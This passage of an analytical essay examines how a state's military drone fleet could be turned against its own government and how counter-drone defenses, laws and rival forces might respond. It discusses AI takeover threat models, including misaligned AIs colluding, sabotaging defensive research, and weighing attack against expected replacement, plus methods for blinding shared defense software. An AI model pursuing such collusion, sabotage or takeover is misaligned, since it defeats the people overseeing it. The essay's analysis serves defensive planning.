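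| 22–23 | 635 | 400 | 39 | 6.1% |
| 26–27 | 519 | 300 | 25 | 4.8% |
| All other attacks | 2,859 | 1,795 | 714 | 25.0% |

Across the four large raids, 7.6% of the drones hit something, compared with 25% in the rest of the month. Decoys explain little of the difference, since the rates for strike drones alone were 13.5% and about 40%.

This is the opposite of what we would expect from simple saturation, but there are other likely reasons for it. Large raids often went deep into Ukraine, so more crews had a chance to shoot at the drones. The raids were also spread over several regions and many hours. Sixty drones reaching one power station together might saturate its defenses, while a raid of 653 would not if only ten arrived at each target. National totals don't show how many drones reached each target at once. Russia also used the drones in the large raids to draw fire away from its missiles,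 so a drone that hit nothing may still have been useful.

Smaller raids more often struck places near the front or the border, such as Kharkiv and Sumy. Anokhin lists these short flights, better antennas and live cameras among the main reasons that strikes became more effective, but he considers the most important factor to be that constant large-scale launches deplete the defenses. Depletion is a less plausible explanation for each night's results given the figures for July and the December raids, though it could build up over weeks.

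A lower hit rate can also come with more damage. The four large raids averaged 43 hits a night, compared with about 26 for the rest of the month. A government whose own buildings were the targets would care more about the number of hits than the percentage. If a state's fleet were redirected against it, the effect of distance would probably be the most worrying pattern in these data, because many of the drones could start much closer to their targets than Russia's do.

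### Hours or seconds of warning

The longest possible warning is the distance to the launch site divided by the drone's speed. At 50 meters a second, a drone launched 500 kilometers away takes 2.8 hours to arrive, compared with 200 seconds in the earlier 10-kilometer example.

| Distance from launch to target | Flight time at 50 m/s | Flight time at 150 m/s (a jet-powered drone) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 km | 2.8 hours | 56 minutes |
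| 50 km | 17 minutes | 5.6 minutes |
| 10 km | 200 seconds | 67 seconds |
| 2 km | 40 seconds | 13 seconds |

If the defenders again need 90 seconds before they can fire, a jet from 10 kilometers away arrives before they have decided.

Defenders get the full 2.8 hours only if somebody sees the drone take off or if sensors along the route detect it. A radar on a 10-meter mast can see a drone flying at 50 meters only when it comes within about 42 kilometers, because the Earth's curve hides it beyond that. The range in kilometers is roughly

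4.12 × (√10 + √50) ≈ 42

with both heights in meters. A single radar at the target would therefore give at most 14 minutes' warning of the drone from 500 kilometers away. Ukraine gets more from its acoustic network, which has tens of thousands of sensors. It also knows where many of the attacks begin. CSIS lists seven launch areas, the busiest of which is Primorsko-Akhtarsk, on the Sea of Azov.

Longer warning gives interceptor crews more attempts, but it helps guns much less. The ten turrets in the earlier example can still engage only 50 drones, because a gun's short range limits it to the last 40 seconds of the flight. Longer warning does give the gunners time to reach their posts and get permission to fire. If the drones start 2 kilometers away and the decision to fire takes 10 seconds, the turrets have 30 seconds left and can engage at most about 37 drones, and if the decision takes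 40 seconds, they can engage none.

Governments could give themselves more time by basing armed drones far from the capital. A drone flying at 50 meters a second would reach the capital in 200 seconds from a base 10 kilometers away, but would need more than an hour from a base 200 kilometers away. Most small quadcopters cannot fly that far.

### Attacks launched from inside Russia and Iran

In two operations in June 2025, attackers launched drones from inside the country they were attacking. In the first, Operation Spiderweb on June 1, Ukraine's security service launched 117 small drones from trucks parked near Russian air bases. The trucks carried the drones in wooden cabins with roofs that opened by remote control. One of the bases, Belaya, is in Siberia, more than 4,000 kilometers from Ukraine. A drone flying there from Ukraine at 50 meters a second would have taken about 22 hours, but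 the flight from a truck a few kilometers away took minutes.

Ukraine said the drones hit 41 aircraft. US officials told Reuters that the drones hit about 20 and destroyed about ten. Russia acknowledged that aircraft had caught fire at two bases and said it had repelled the attacks at three others. Even by the American estimate, drones that each cost a tiny fraction of a bomber's price destroyed aircraft that Russia no longer builds, at bases that had seemed too far away to attack.

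Israel did something similar on June 13, at the start of its air campaign against Iran. Its intelligence agency, Mossad, had smuggled drones and guided weapons into Iran. According to Israeli officials, agents used them against air-defense sites and missile launchers, launching some of the drones from a secret base near Tehran, while Israeli aircraft attacked from outside. Most of the details come from the Israeli side, and the damage done by the drones is hard to separate from the damage done by the aircraft.

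In both cases the defenders had prepared mainly for threats from beyond their borders. Russia had relied on its bases' distance from the border, and Iran had built its air defenses to stop foreign aircraft and missiles. Neither helped much against weapons already inside the country. A redirected fleet would have the same advantage without smuggling, because its drones would already be near the capital for official reasons, with soldiers to maintain them.

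But these attacks hit aircraft parked in the open and equipment whose positions the attackers had studied. The Ukrainians needed about a year and a half to prepare and used 117 drones, far fewer than a fleet of thousands. Their trucks also stood in unguarded places, while most of a state's own drones are inside fenced bases. A loyal guard there can notice that something is wrong and block the launch rail with a vehicle.

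### Why most drones could not join the first attack

Most of a fleet is not ready to fly, which counts against the pessimistic scenario. New drones usually arrive in crates, and somebody has to unpack them, charge their batteries and load their software. In August, some of the Pentagon's drones were waiting for inspectors.

Attack drones are often stored apart from their warheads. Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon reveals preferred munitions for one-way attack drones*, reports that separate companies are competing to supply the explosives, which have to fit any drone design. Armies generally keep explosives in guarded magazines away from other equipment. A small attack drone can do little more than ram someone until a soldier fits its warhead.

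Many of the rest don't have the range to reach Washington. In the first Gauntlet, only 24% of the drones flew 10 kilometers. In the second trial, all 11 models that Pentagon testers flew over a long distance reached 15 kilometers, but a drone with that range still couldn't reach Washington from another state. The larger one-way attack drones fly much farther. CSIS gives a range of 2,000 to 2,500 kilometers for two of the newer models Russia uses. But the more than 1,300 that the Pentagon sent to Central Command are in the Middle East, and no drone of that class could cross the Atlantic from there. They would be more dangerous to American troops and their hosts in the region.

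Militaries also still seem to need trained people to run their drone fleets. Anokhin suggests that a shortage of trained operators may have limited Russia's launches, because more of its Shaheds now carry live cameras that a person has to watch. The 2027 request includes $4.3 billion to train operators, planners and commanders, among other things. Vincent reports that the organizers of Autonomous Warfare Command planned, by December 4, to tell the armed services to set up careers in robotics.

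These limits multiply. Suppose that a country has ordered 200,000 small attack drones. Its factories have delivered 60% of them, about the share the Pentagon had received of its first order in August. The other figures are invented. Three-quarters of the delivered drones are at home, a tenth of those have warheads fitted or close at hand, a fifth of the armed ones are within range of an important target, and half of the crews obey the attacker. The number that can take part is

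200,000 × 0.6 × 0.75 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 900

That is less than 0.5% of the order, but it is enough to send 200 drones to each of four sites. If the defenses at each site can engage only 50, at least 600 drones would get through. So the critics are right that the headline figure of 200,000 greatly exaggerates the danger, but the remaining drones could still do a lot of harm if the attacker concentrated them well.

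A second wave would be harder to launch, because the attacker would need to move warheads and fuel from depots to launch sites while loyal forces tried to stop the trucks. The attacker could not count on new drones either, at least in the United States, where suppliers fell months behind schedule in peacetime. CSIS argues that the best place to destroy a Shahed is on the ground. Loyal forces are in a much better position to do that than Ukraine is, because they are in the same country as the bases.

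### Automated bases

Automation could weaken all of these limits, some more than others. Some police forces already use rooftop docks that store, charge and launch a quadcopter with nobody present. If armies kept armed drones in similar docks instead of crates, an order sent over a network could launch them within seconds, and an attacker with enough access could send that order.

The Pentagon has requested $13.5 billion for a logistics network that would include leased sites, "thousands of modular container platforms" and frequent movement by commercial carriers. Further details are classified, and some containers might only transport drones or supplies. A container that also charged and launched drones would solve the range problem, because an ordinary truck could carry short-range models to within a few kilometers of a city. Operation Spiderweb used trucks in much this way, and the drivers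 reportedly did not know what they were carrying.

Larger drones could also carry smaller ones. Russia has tested Shaheds that release small attack drones near the front, according to DroneXL. Oleksiy Honcharuk, a former Ukrainian prime minister who advises a drone brigade, expects that Shaheds may eventually launch small drones directly into cities. A drone with a 15-kilometer range could then reach targets hundreds of kilometers from its base.

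Storing warheads separately from the drones would be a stronger barrier if people had to unlock the magazine and fit each warhead by hand. Robots could do that work, but it would be simpler to leave the drones armed in their containers. Commanders have a good reason to want this, since drones without warheads are useless against a surprise attack by a foreign enemy.

Automated bases would need fewer people to prepare drones, and better software would need fewer people to fly them. The 2027 request includes $4.5 billion for "collaborative autonomy", part of which is for what it calls intent-based tasking, in which a commander states a goal and software works out what each drone should do. An attacker could then move hundreds of drones with a single false order, instead of having to deceive or persuade hundreds of pilots.

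Distance from home is the limit that automation would change least. Drones in the Middle East would still take weeks to reach the United States by ship, and dockworkers and customs officers could notice them.

In the example above, suppose automation raises the share of drones with warheads from a tenth to a half, doubles the share within range to two-fifths, and removes the need for obedient crews. The number of drones that can take part rises from 900 to 18,000, even though the country has bought no more drones. Readiness can therefore matter more than fleet size, and a government that tracked only purchases would miss the change.

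Automation would also help the defense. Honcharuk wants walls of interceptors that launch by themselves as soon as radar detects an attacker. They could save most of the 90 seconds of human delay, a large saving in a 200-second attack. But a redirected drone that still counted as friendly would not trigger the interceptors.

Fitting warheads by hand, an option raised earlier for interceptors, might suit long-range attack drones better. An intruder could not launch a large armed force remotely, but the country would need perhaps a few more hours to ready its drones against a foreign enemy. That delay might be too dangerous for a country with a hostile army on its border. A country whose likely enemies are an ocean away could accept it more easily, at least for the drones it keeps near its own cities.

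## Who controls the defenses

Whoever controls the command software decides which drones the defenses treat as hostile. Defenders also need legal authority to fire, which may come from the same officials who own the fleet. Some people therefore want someone other than the national military to control part of the defense.

### One command program for many weapons

Counter-drone equipment comes from many manufacturers, and one company's radar can't direct another company's gun unless command software connects them. The software has to match reports of the same object from different sensors, then send that object's track to a weapon within range.

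In March 2026, the US task force JIATF 401 chose Lattice as its command-and-control software for counter-drone defenses. Lattice is made by Anduril, an American company that also builds drones. It became the common platform for every counter-drone system that agencies buy through the government's marketplace, according to Defense One's *Anduril secures $87M contract for a common counter-unmanned C2 program* (2026). Unmanned Airspace's *JIATF-401 USD87M contract is Anduril’s first task order under new enterprise agreement* reports that the $87 million contract is the first order under a much larger agreement. That agreement is capped at $20 billion over ten years, but the U.S. Army (2026) explained that it had not committed the money and that the last five years are optional.

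The task force wanted soldiers and federal agents to see the same picture of the airspace. Its director, Brigadier General Ross, said that tests had shown the need for a common system and that a visit to Ukraine had confirmed it (Scher, 2026, *Joint Interagency Task Force spearheads contract, unifies drone defenses*). At an exercise in Arizona in September, at least 20 companies had to feed their radar tracks and targeting data directly into Lattice. A test official said the goal was "plug-and-play" equipment that a base could buy, move and connect as needed (Vincent, 2026, *What's unique about Northcom's Falcon Peak 26.2 counter-drone exercise*).

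Vincent (2026) reports in *One year in, America’s counter-drone task force* that officials are hurrying to build a national counter-drone surveillance network that would serve federal agencies and police as well as the military.

A chain of radars that share data could follow a drone from a distant launch site and give the capital hours of warning instead of minutes. Isolating a defense from that data can also be dangerous, as the *Gettysburg* shooting suggests.

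### Blinding the defenses or aiming them

An attacker who controls the common software could defeat the defenses without damaging any weapons. The attacker could delete the tracks of redirected drones so that they disappear from crews' displays, or keep labeling those drones as friendly. The attacker could also order the weapons not to fire.

The attacker could also turn the defenses against loyal forces by labeling a minister's helicopter as hostile. False tracks could also overload the defenses. If a site can engage 50 drones in the time available, 50 false tracks appearing just ahead of the real drones could use up that time. A laser crew would soon notice that its camera showed nothing, but an interceptor sent after a false track would be unavailable for several minutes.

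The damage depends on how well each site can work alone. A machine gunner who sees a drone diving at the building can shoot at it regardless of what the screen shows, but an automated turret that accepts targets only from the network can't fire on its own. Plug-and-play equipment may or may not be able to work alone, because a radar that connects easily to Lattice may also have its own display and controls.

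The American fleet and its defenses already share a supplier, Anduril. Defense One reports that the Army is using the company's Lattice software to build its next-generation command platform, and Anduril's drones are among the products that agencies can buy under the larger agreement. The Army could run the two systems on separate networks, with different accounts and keys. But a flaw in the shared code would exist in both, and a malicious software update from the supplier could turn many drones against the state at once and disable the defenses too.

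In 2025, Reuters reported on an internal Army memo that rated an early version of the new command platform "very high risk", partly because the Army could not verify that the software was secure. Anduril said the memo described an outdated version.

The defenses could also fail without a break-in if they shared an AI model with the fleet. If the AI that plans drone missions and the AI that labels tracks were copies of one misaligned model, the second copy might help the first.

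A simple calculation shows when sharing becomes a bad bargain. Suppose that a country has five regional defenses. When common software links them, each stops 80% of the drones that attack it. When they work separately, each stops 60%, and an attacker has a 20% chance of disabling each one. Let *q* be the chance that the attacker disables the common software, and all five defenses with it. The average share of drones stopped is

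linked: (1 − *q*) × 80%

separate: 0.8 × 60% = 48%

The linked defenses do better on average as long as *q* is below 40%. It probably is against a foreign enemy, but it could be higher against an attacker who has already taken over the same military's drones, because that attacker may hold the accounts, the source code or the loyalty of the commanders. The chance of losing all five defenses is also *q* if they are linked, but 0.03% (0.2⁵) if they are separate and fail independently. The figures are invented, but they show that the best design against a foreign air force may be a poor one against a redirected fleet.

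A compromise is to let each site receive the national picture through a link that its crew can cut. The site would keep its own radar, list of friendly aircraft and manual trigger. The crew would still have to realize that the picture was false, perhaps because a lookout reported a drone that the screen did not show.

### Who may stop a drone in the United States

Destroying a drone is normally a federal crime in the United States, because the law treats drones as aircraft. Congress has made exceptions for the military, which may protect its bases and certain other facilities, and for the Justice and Homeland Security departments, which have had similar powers since 2018.

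The SAFER SKIES Act, part of the 2026 defense act signed in December 2025, extended these powers to state and local police and to prison agencies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (2026), officers who want to jam, seize or destroy drones must first complete a two-week course at an FBI center in Alabama. Their agency must write a plan for each operation, notify the FBI in advance, and alert the aviation regulator within five minutes of activating the equipment. A site with ongoing operations, such as a prison or a power plant, can get a standing plan for up to a year, which would matter a great deal in a surprise attack.

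By July 1, 2026, the center had trained 61 officers from 46 of the country's roughly 18,000 police agencies. Under the Department of Justice's *28 CFR Part 124*, a certified officer must personally give the command to stop a drone, not just supervise someone else. Keeping one certified officer on duty at all times takes at least 4.2 people working 40 hours a week, so the 61 officers could staff about 14 posts nationwide. The number of trained officers has probably grown since then, but 61 were too few to meet a large attack.

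These police defenses also depend partly on the military. The Defense Department helps maintain the list of equipment that police may use, and it is building a marketplace where police can consult the military's test data and find approved products. Inside Unmanned Systems' *JIATF-401 Partners with FBI to Expand C-UAS Training for Law Enforcement* (2026) reports that JIATF 401 has placed instructors at the FBI center. All this helps a small police department buy equipment that works, but it could also leave a police force with the same software and suppliers as the fleet it might have to stop.

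The federal executive also has legal control over local defenses, which matters if the attacker is a president trying to seize power. The attorney general oversees how police use their new powers. In the Senate version of the *SAFER SKIES Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), an agency that knowingly acts without the required federal coordination risks a fine of up to $100,000 per violation or the suspension of its authority. The police powers expire at the end of 2031 unless Congress renews them (FCC, 2026). A president who controlled these departments could suspend local defenses before using the fleet. A police chief would still have the equipment and could defy the order, but would have to be very sure that the president was acting unlawfully.

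### Whether those powers cover a military drone

The U.S. Code lets trained police act against an "unmanned aircraft" that poses a credible threat, and as written, this appears to cover military drones. *CHAPTER 448* of the Code defines the term as an aircraft that operates without the possibility of direct human intervention from on board, and the definition has no ownership requirement.

The Justice Department's definition of a credible threat fits a redirected drone well. Signs of a threat include approaching a protected place, ignoring warnings and carrying attachments that suggest the drone can do harm. The certified officer closest to the situation makes the decision in real time. That officer could stop an armed drone diving at a state capitol without working out whose it was, which avoids much of the identification problem.

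The act sets aside only certain federal laws, including those against destroying aircraft, hacking computers and interfering with satellites. It doesn't set aside the laws against damaging government property or interfering with military communications. It also doesn't mention Section 333 of the Communications Act, which prohibits interference with radio stations "operated by the United States Government", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026) explains.

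The FCC's staff tried to solve the Section 333 problem in July by ruling that police in the program may receive "derivative immunity", which extends the federal government's own immunity to them. CTIA, the wireless industry's trade group, challenged the ruling in August, arguing that only agents of the federal government can receive this immunity and that the police act independently. Even if the ruling is right about ordinary drones, it would be odd for police to rely on the federal government's immunity to jam the federal government's own aircraft.

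Congress was evidently thinking of smugglers, terrorists and careless hobbyists. A court might well excuse an officer who acted to save lives, and a lawful government would not want to prosecute an officer who had defended it. The legal uncertainty does more harm before an attack, because a police department can't easily practice jamming military drones, or buy equipment to do it, if it needs approval from the departments it would be defending against.

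Detection is much less restricted. The Justice Department's rule doesn't apply to police who detect drones only with cameras, microphones or radar, though a radar may need a radio license. A state government could therefore build its own network of cameras and microphones, with its own software, and use it to check the military's information on drone activity.

Germany separates the police from the military more sharply. Its 16 states run most of the police under their own laws, and the constitution allows the armed forces to act at home only in limited circumstances, such as helping the police in a disaster or fighting organized armed insurgents whom the police can't contain. In 2006 the Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the air force shoot down hijacked airliners, mainly because this would kill innocent passengers. A drone has no passengers, and in November 2025 the federal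 cabinet approved a bill to let the military shoot down dangerous drones when the police need help.

If Germany's military drones attacked its government, the state police would not need a federal certificate to respond, but they would have few weapons that could stop a large drone. The new bill adds firepower by bringing in the military, but that would not help if the attack came from the military's own command system.

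### Buterin's case for independent defenses

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants defenses that don't depend on a central authority being trustworthy. *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025) describes decentralized "defensive acceleration", the idea that people should speed up technologies that protect them without giving central authorities more power. Buterin thinks militaries are the most likely source of an AI catastrophe and that governments will usually exempt them from safety rules. One of his proposals is to make the owners of hacked equipment liable for harm that an AI does with it, which would give them a reason to secure it.

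Buterin applied this thinking to drones in a July 2025 essay about *AI 2027*, a scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and others. In its darker ending, an AI called Consensus-1 kills most people with engineered diseases and sends drones after the survivors. He objects that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous new powers while everyone else's defenses barely improve. Kokotajlo reposted the essay with his own objections in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), and other researchers joined the discussion.

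Much of Buterin's essay is about disease, but the three preconditions he sets for success apply equally to drones. One is that local authorities run physical security, including anti-drone defenses, and that Consensus-1 doesn't control them all. He thought governments "could get lazy and all depend on Palantir", the data company, or could combine local and open-source technology. Eight months later, the United States chose a single program from a different company. The precondition hasn't failed completely, because local police still have their own commanders, but the trend is against it.

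Buterin also assumes that an attacker could not hack every defense at once. He expects cybersecurity to favor the defender eventually, because developers could use AI to find the flaws in their software before releasing it. He concedes that an attacker with exclusive access to a superb bug-finding AI would have the advantage in the short term. Even flawless software would still obey someone with a valid account, so better security would help against an intruder but do little against a president or an AI that already has permission to give orders. Stopping them requires somebody else to hold the accounts, which is the purpose of local control.

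People must also remain willing to defend themselves. An AI that dominated the news could persuade them that defenses were unnecessary, or that anyone building them was a criminal. Buterin proposes a wider range of news sources and personal AI assistants that are loyal to their users. He doubts that everyone would have such an assistant in time, but thinks it might be enough if politicians, civil servants and programmers did.

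If these conditions hold, the defenses don't have to win. Buterin argues that a high chance of even partial failure would deter an AI that already had a powerful position. Suppose that an attacker loses everything if it fails. Let *V* be the value of success to the attacker, *W* the value of waiting and *p* the chance of success. It should attack only if

*p* × *V* > *W*

An AI that already has great influence might value waiting at 60% of the value of a successful takeover. It would then attack only if its chance of success were above 60%, so a defense that reduced the chance from 90% to 50% would deter it. But an AI that expected its developers to replace it next month, or a president who expected to go to prison after losing an election, might value waiting at only 5%. Neither would be deterred until the chance of success fell below 5%. Deterrence could also just delay an attack, because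 a patient attacker can use its influence to weaken the defenses while it waits.

### Replies about firepower, collusion and sabotage

Kokotajlo accepts that such defenses might prevent a sudden, total victory, but doesn't think they would win the war that followed. In his example, a French power grid that resists hacking is not enough, because France would also have to defeat a vast army of robots and drones built in the United States and China. He also thinks protecting every potential victim is often impractical. Societies deal with murder mainly by catching murderers rather than by giving everyone body armor.

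His point about firepower is much stronger for the world of *AI 2027* than for 2026. In 2026, a defense that survives the first day could still give ground crews time to stop helping the attacker.

Lukas Finnveden, a co-author of Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, raises a similar objection about forces within one country. He doubts that all the AI-equipped police in the United States could compete with an AI-equipped national military. He suggests dividing the military itself into independent units that use AI systems from different companies. But he worries that these systems might all be misaligned and could then cooperate to overthrow humanity and share the spoils.

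Tom Davidson, another co-author, asks why the AIs would side with each other and not with a group of humans. He points out that a single defector could expose all the others, and that humans could reward it under laws they intend to keep. AIs planning to break the law, he argues, have less reason to trust one another's promises. Finnveden replies that the chance of people making such an offer is below 50%, even if it would work. He also expects that sufficiently capable AIs could present arguments too complicated for humans to judge, so people might not know which informer to believe. Davidson concedes that AIs may eventually become better than humans at pursuing useful deals, but he thinks a few people could make a credible offer without waiting for everyone to agree.

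Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, doubts that trustworthy defenses would exist. In the scenario, AIs design the new technology, and the best of them belong to one coalition. Demski argues that if a defensive invention threatened the coalition's plan, these AIs could fail to produce it or produce a poor version. Having hundreds of AI companies might not help, because they would train their systems on similar data with similar methods.

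AI agents already have a small part in buying counter-drone equipment. They inform the purchasing plans of the task force JIATF-401, according to *How AI agents are informing JIATF-401’s procurement plans after Falcon Peak* (Vincent, 2026). Nothing suggests that their advice is biased, and advising on purchases is a much smaller role than designing the weapons. Still, a dishonest AI adviser could weaken the defenses just by recommending the wrong interceptor.

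Davidson replies that a company might be able to detect the sabotage. It could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and separately ask human experts for theirs. If the experts found an excellent idea that the AI had missed, the company would have some evidence of sabotage and could train the AI to stop. Davidson doubts that a company would go to this much trouble. Kokotajlo expects that the evidence would be too ambiguous anyway, because people would disagree about which ideas were important. He compares this to the public's failure to make OpenAI reform its governance. Finnveden thinks pressure would work if the whole company supported it. Kokotajlo agrees, but expects the company's leaders to trust their AI.

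Drone defenses are easier for buyers to check than open-ended research, because buyers can test the product. An army that flies 100 target drones at a new interceptor will find out if it usually misses. A hidden instruction is harder to detect, since the interceptor could hit all 100 targets and still be programmed not to attack a drone that transmits a secret signal. Defenders would also need the software inspected by people or AI systems that had no part in writing it.

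The two sides also disagree about timing. Kokotajlo fears that a trustworthy AI six months behind the leader would be too late to help. Davidson thinks the delay would be acceptable, because deploying physical equipment at scale takes years. The slow deliveries to the Pentagon support Davidson's view for now.

Collusion and sabotage by AIs matter much less if the attacker is an ordinary hacker or a president with obedient machines. In those cases the main question is whether an independent force could have enough firepower, and there is historical evidence on that.

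### What happened when rulers built rival forces

Rulers have long kept a separate armed force to protect themselves from the regular army. James Quinlivan's *Coup-Proofing* (1999) examines this practice in Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria. Rulers there built forces outside the regular army's command, such as the Saudi National Guard and Iraq's Republican Guard, and relied on people tied to them by family, tribe or religion. They also set up several security agencies that watched the army and one another.

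Quinlivan observed that the second force can be smaller than the army, because it only has to be able to fight the disloyal units that can reach the capital in time. This partly answers Finnveden, since police defenses might need to stop only the redirected drones within range of the government. But a tank brigade 300 kilometers away needs many hours to arrive, while a jet-powered drone needs about half an hour, so a drone fleet has many more units that can arrive in time.

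*Preventing Coups d'État* (2018), by political scientist Erica De Bruin, tests the idea on a larger scale, using her data on security forces in 110 countries from 1960 to 2010. Coup attempts were less likely to succeed where rulers had counterbalanced the military with other armed forces. But these forces did not seem to deter attempts, and creating a new one increased the risk of an attempt in the following year. Officers may see a new rival as a threat to their budget and status, and decide to act before it is ready. De Bruin's book *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020) adds that when one of these forces resists a coup, the fighting can grow into a civil war.

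The evidence has limits. Rulers who already fear a coup have more reason to create a rival force, so some of the coup attempts might have happened without one. A county police department with interceptors is also very different from a presidential guard, because it doesn't exist to keep one person in power.

Even so, De Bruin's results count against Buterin's deterrence argument. Independent forces made coups more likely to fail, but people still attempted them. Those plotters may have misjudged their chances, and an AI might calculate more carefully. But the historical record gives little reason to expect that likely failure will deter a human leader or a group of officers.

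A second force can also turn on the government it protects. Sudan's president Omar al-Bashir built up the Rapid Support Forces partly as a counterweight to the army. In 2019 their commander joined the army in removing him. The two forces have been at war since April 2023, and the fighting has driven more than ten million people from their homes.

A government that wanted independent drone defenses could reduce these risks by giving them to many existing police forces, so that no single new commander gained much power. It could also limit the defenses to short-range weapons, which can protect a building but can't capture one. The most dangerous time might be after the defenses are announced but before they are ready, since anyone planning to use the fleet would have a reason to act then.

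### The military, the police or an ally

A government can leave its defenses with the military that owns the fleet, give some to separately supplied police, or ask an allied state for help. The police in the table have their own software, keys and suppliers, unlike police in the current American program.

| Owner | Independence | Firepower | Risk of abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same military | Low: shares commanders, networks and suppliers with the fleet | High: includes fighters and long-range missiles | One leader or intruder could control both the fleet and the defenses |
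| Separately supplied police | High if local officials control it | Moderate: can stop small, slow drones, but few jets or missiles | Could use its equipment against protesters or political rivals |
| Allied state | High, unless it shares software with the fleet's owner | High, but often far away | Could support the wrong side or demand favors |

The military is the natural choice to control defenses against a foreign enemy, and it would remain useful if only some of its units turned against the state. It is a poor choice if the problem lies in the command system all its units share. Separating the air defense command from the drone command would help if the two didn't use the same accounts or software.

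Cheap interceptors have made the police option more realistic. A large city could afford the $2.5 million for the 840 interceptors in the earlier example. But police could misuse their equipment, for example by jamming journalists' drones at a protest. The American rule forbids officers to use their powers solely to disrupt people exercising free-speech rights, but the ban works only if it is enforced.

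Allies are the most clearly separate from a domestic plot, and they have stopped coups before. On December 7, 2025, soldiers in Benin announced on television that they had removed the president. Neighboring Nigeria sent fighter jets and troops at the government's request, and the coup failed. France also restored Gabon's president by force in 1964, then kept great influence over the country for decades.

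An ally would have to know whose request to answer. In Benin the president was the target, but a president who was using the fleet to seize power would also control the diplomats and could tell allies that the legislature was staging the coup. A treaty could name several officials who may ask for help, such as the head of the legislature and the chief justice. It would also have to specify how an ally could verify their identity, because a capable AI could imitate a voice or forge a message.

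Shared technology could also weaken an ally's independence. Ross said that a common command system would give "our operators, agents and allies" immediate access to the best tools. An ally that adopted Lattice would work more smoothly with American forces, but a flaw that disabled American defenses might disable the ally's as well.

In the case of the United States, no ally could quickly send enough aircraft to defend Washington. Foreign forces that fired on a nuclear-armed state's drones would also risk starting a war if that state's commanders misunderstood what was happening. Canada is in the best position to help because it monitors North American airspace with the United States through a joint command, NORAD. Canadian officers watching their own radars could at least tell loyal Americans that the drones over their capital had come from an American base, even if the screens in Washington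 showed nothing.

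## When only part of a state's forces turn on it

A warning from Canada would help only if some American units were still loyal and able to act on it. In a partial redirection, an attacker controls some of a state's units, drone models or bases, and the government keeps the rest. Counter-drone defenses are most useful in this case, because most of the five conditions are easier to meet. The attacker has fewer drones, so it is less likely to saturate a site. Some radars and interceptors belong to units the attacker does not control. Crews may also have a clue to which of the state's drones have turned hostile, such as the base they came from. If the defenses hold for a few hours, loyal troops can use that time to retake the base.

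Forethought argues, more worryingly, that an attacker might need only a fraction of the military, because coups have succeeded with "just a few battalions" when the plotters kept other forces from intervening. Its examples include the 60 troops who deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 and the ten soldiers who carried out Ghana's 1981 coup. A third example, the 150 soldiers who overthrew Gabon's president, partly counts against the argument, because France reversed that coup in 1964.

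Other forces may stay out because they fear bloodshed, believe the coup is popular or don't understand what is happening until it is too late. An attacker with powerful AI could create some of these conditions. In one of Forethought's scenarios, officers hack the AI system that most of the military uses for advice, and it tells everyone the coup already has broad support. Very few of a government's forces could therefore fight for it, even if most of them never join the coup.

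Three revolts by human crews provide some evidence about what a loyal remainder can do.

### Venezuela, November 1992

Before dawn on November 27, 1992, rebel officers under Brigadier General Visconti seized El Libertador, Venezuela's main air base. Cooper and Sosa (2003), in *Venezuelan Coup Attempt, 1992*, write that Visconti had gathered much of the air force there, including all 24 of the country's F-16s, on the pretext of preparing an air show. During the assault, two loyal pilots took off in two F-16s that were on alert. They had no time to put on the suits that help pilots stay conscious in tight turns. They flew to Barquisimeto, about 300 kilometers from Caracas, where they found suits and fuel.

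The rebels bombed the presidential palace and the foreign ministry, mostly with Broncos and Tucanos, slow propeller aircraft that defenders could recognize fairly easily. In Cooper and Sosa's account, the only loyal jets are the two F-16s and no rebel flies an F-16, so a soldier in Caracas could reasonably treat any Bronco diving at the palace as hostile.

The two F-16s probably shot down three aircraft, though sources disagree. Cooper and Sosa describe three kills, two Broncos and a Tucano, but their captions give four. The War Zone's *Watch This Crazy Video Of A Venezuelan F-16 Gunning Down An OV-10* also gives three, while Small Wars Journal writes that the F-16s shot down two of the coup's pilots. Troops on the ground shot down about as many. Cooper and Sosa describe three Broncos lost to ground fire, one to a small guided missile and the others to guns, although a caption implies only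 two.

Air defense helped significantly, but it did not end the coup alone. The rebel air strikes failed to stop the army, which retook a captured television station and had sent columns toward the rebel air bases by noon. The F-16s also strafed those bases. That afternoon, Visconti and 92 others fled to Peru in a transport plane.

The government was also lucky. Rebel aircraft made a surprise attack on Barquisimeto while the F-16s were elsewhere, and destroyed at least five F-5 fighters on the ground. If the attack had come while the F-16s were refueling there, the government might have lost its only fighters in action.

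An earlier Venezuelan revolt shows that a ruler can win the air battle and still lose power. On January 1, 1958, guard units shot down two rebel jets that were attacking the palace of the dictator Marcos Pérez Jiménez, and the leaders of the revolt fled. But the army and navy continued the revolt, mass demonstrations supported it, and Pérez Jiménez fell on January 23.

### Turkey, July 2016

On the night of July 15, 2016, rebel F-16s from Akıncı air base, northwest of Ankara, flew over the capital at rooftop height. The Aviationist's *All the details about the air ops and aerial battle over Turkey* (2016) reports that there were up to six. One bombed a police special forces headquarters, killing 47 officers, and rebel aircraft also attacked parliament.

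In theory, the government could easily have identified the rebel jets. Hürriyet Daily News' *Aerial wars on the night of the coup attempt* reports that the military's General Staff had closed the airspace to military jets at 7:05 p.m., about three hours before the rebels took off. The rebels also flew with their identification transponders switched off. It was harder to find out who was loyal on the ground, and even later accounts disagree. Hürriyet lists Balıkesir among the bases the plotters controlled, but The Aviationist reports that loyal F-16s took off from there.

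Hürriyet Daily News' *How the PM ordered to shoot on the night of the coup* describes four generals who tried to direct the response by mobile phone while driving to the operations center at Eskişehir. The plotters had listed the driver as their martial-law commander for that city. Meanwhile, commanders told Prime Minister Binali Yıldırım that their jets were unarmed and would take two hours to load, and one general asked him to put his order in writing.

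The operations center recorded authorization to shoot down rebel aircraft at about 04:36, more than six hours after the first takeoff. Loyal pilots were to warn an aircraft first and engage it if it disobeyed, which is the same test used in a grounding order. The first armed jets left Erzurum, in the east, at 04:53, according to Yeni Şafak's *July 15 Coup Attempt 5. Repelling the putschists and operations* (2016). The government had regained control of the airspace by 06:30.

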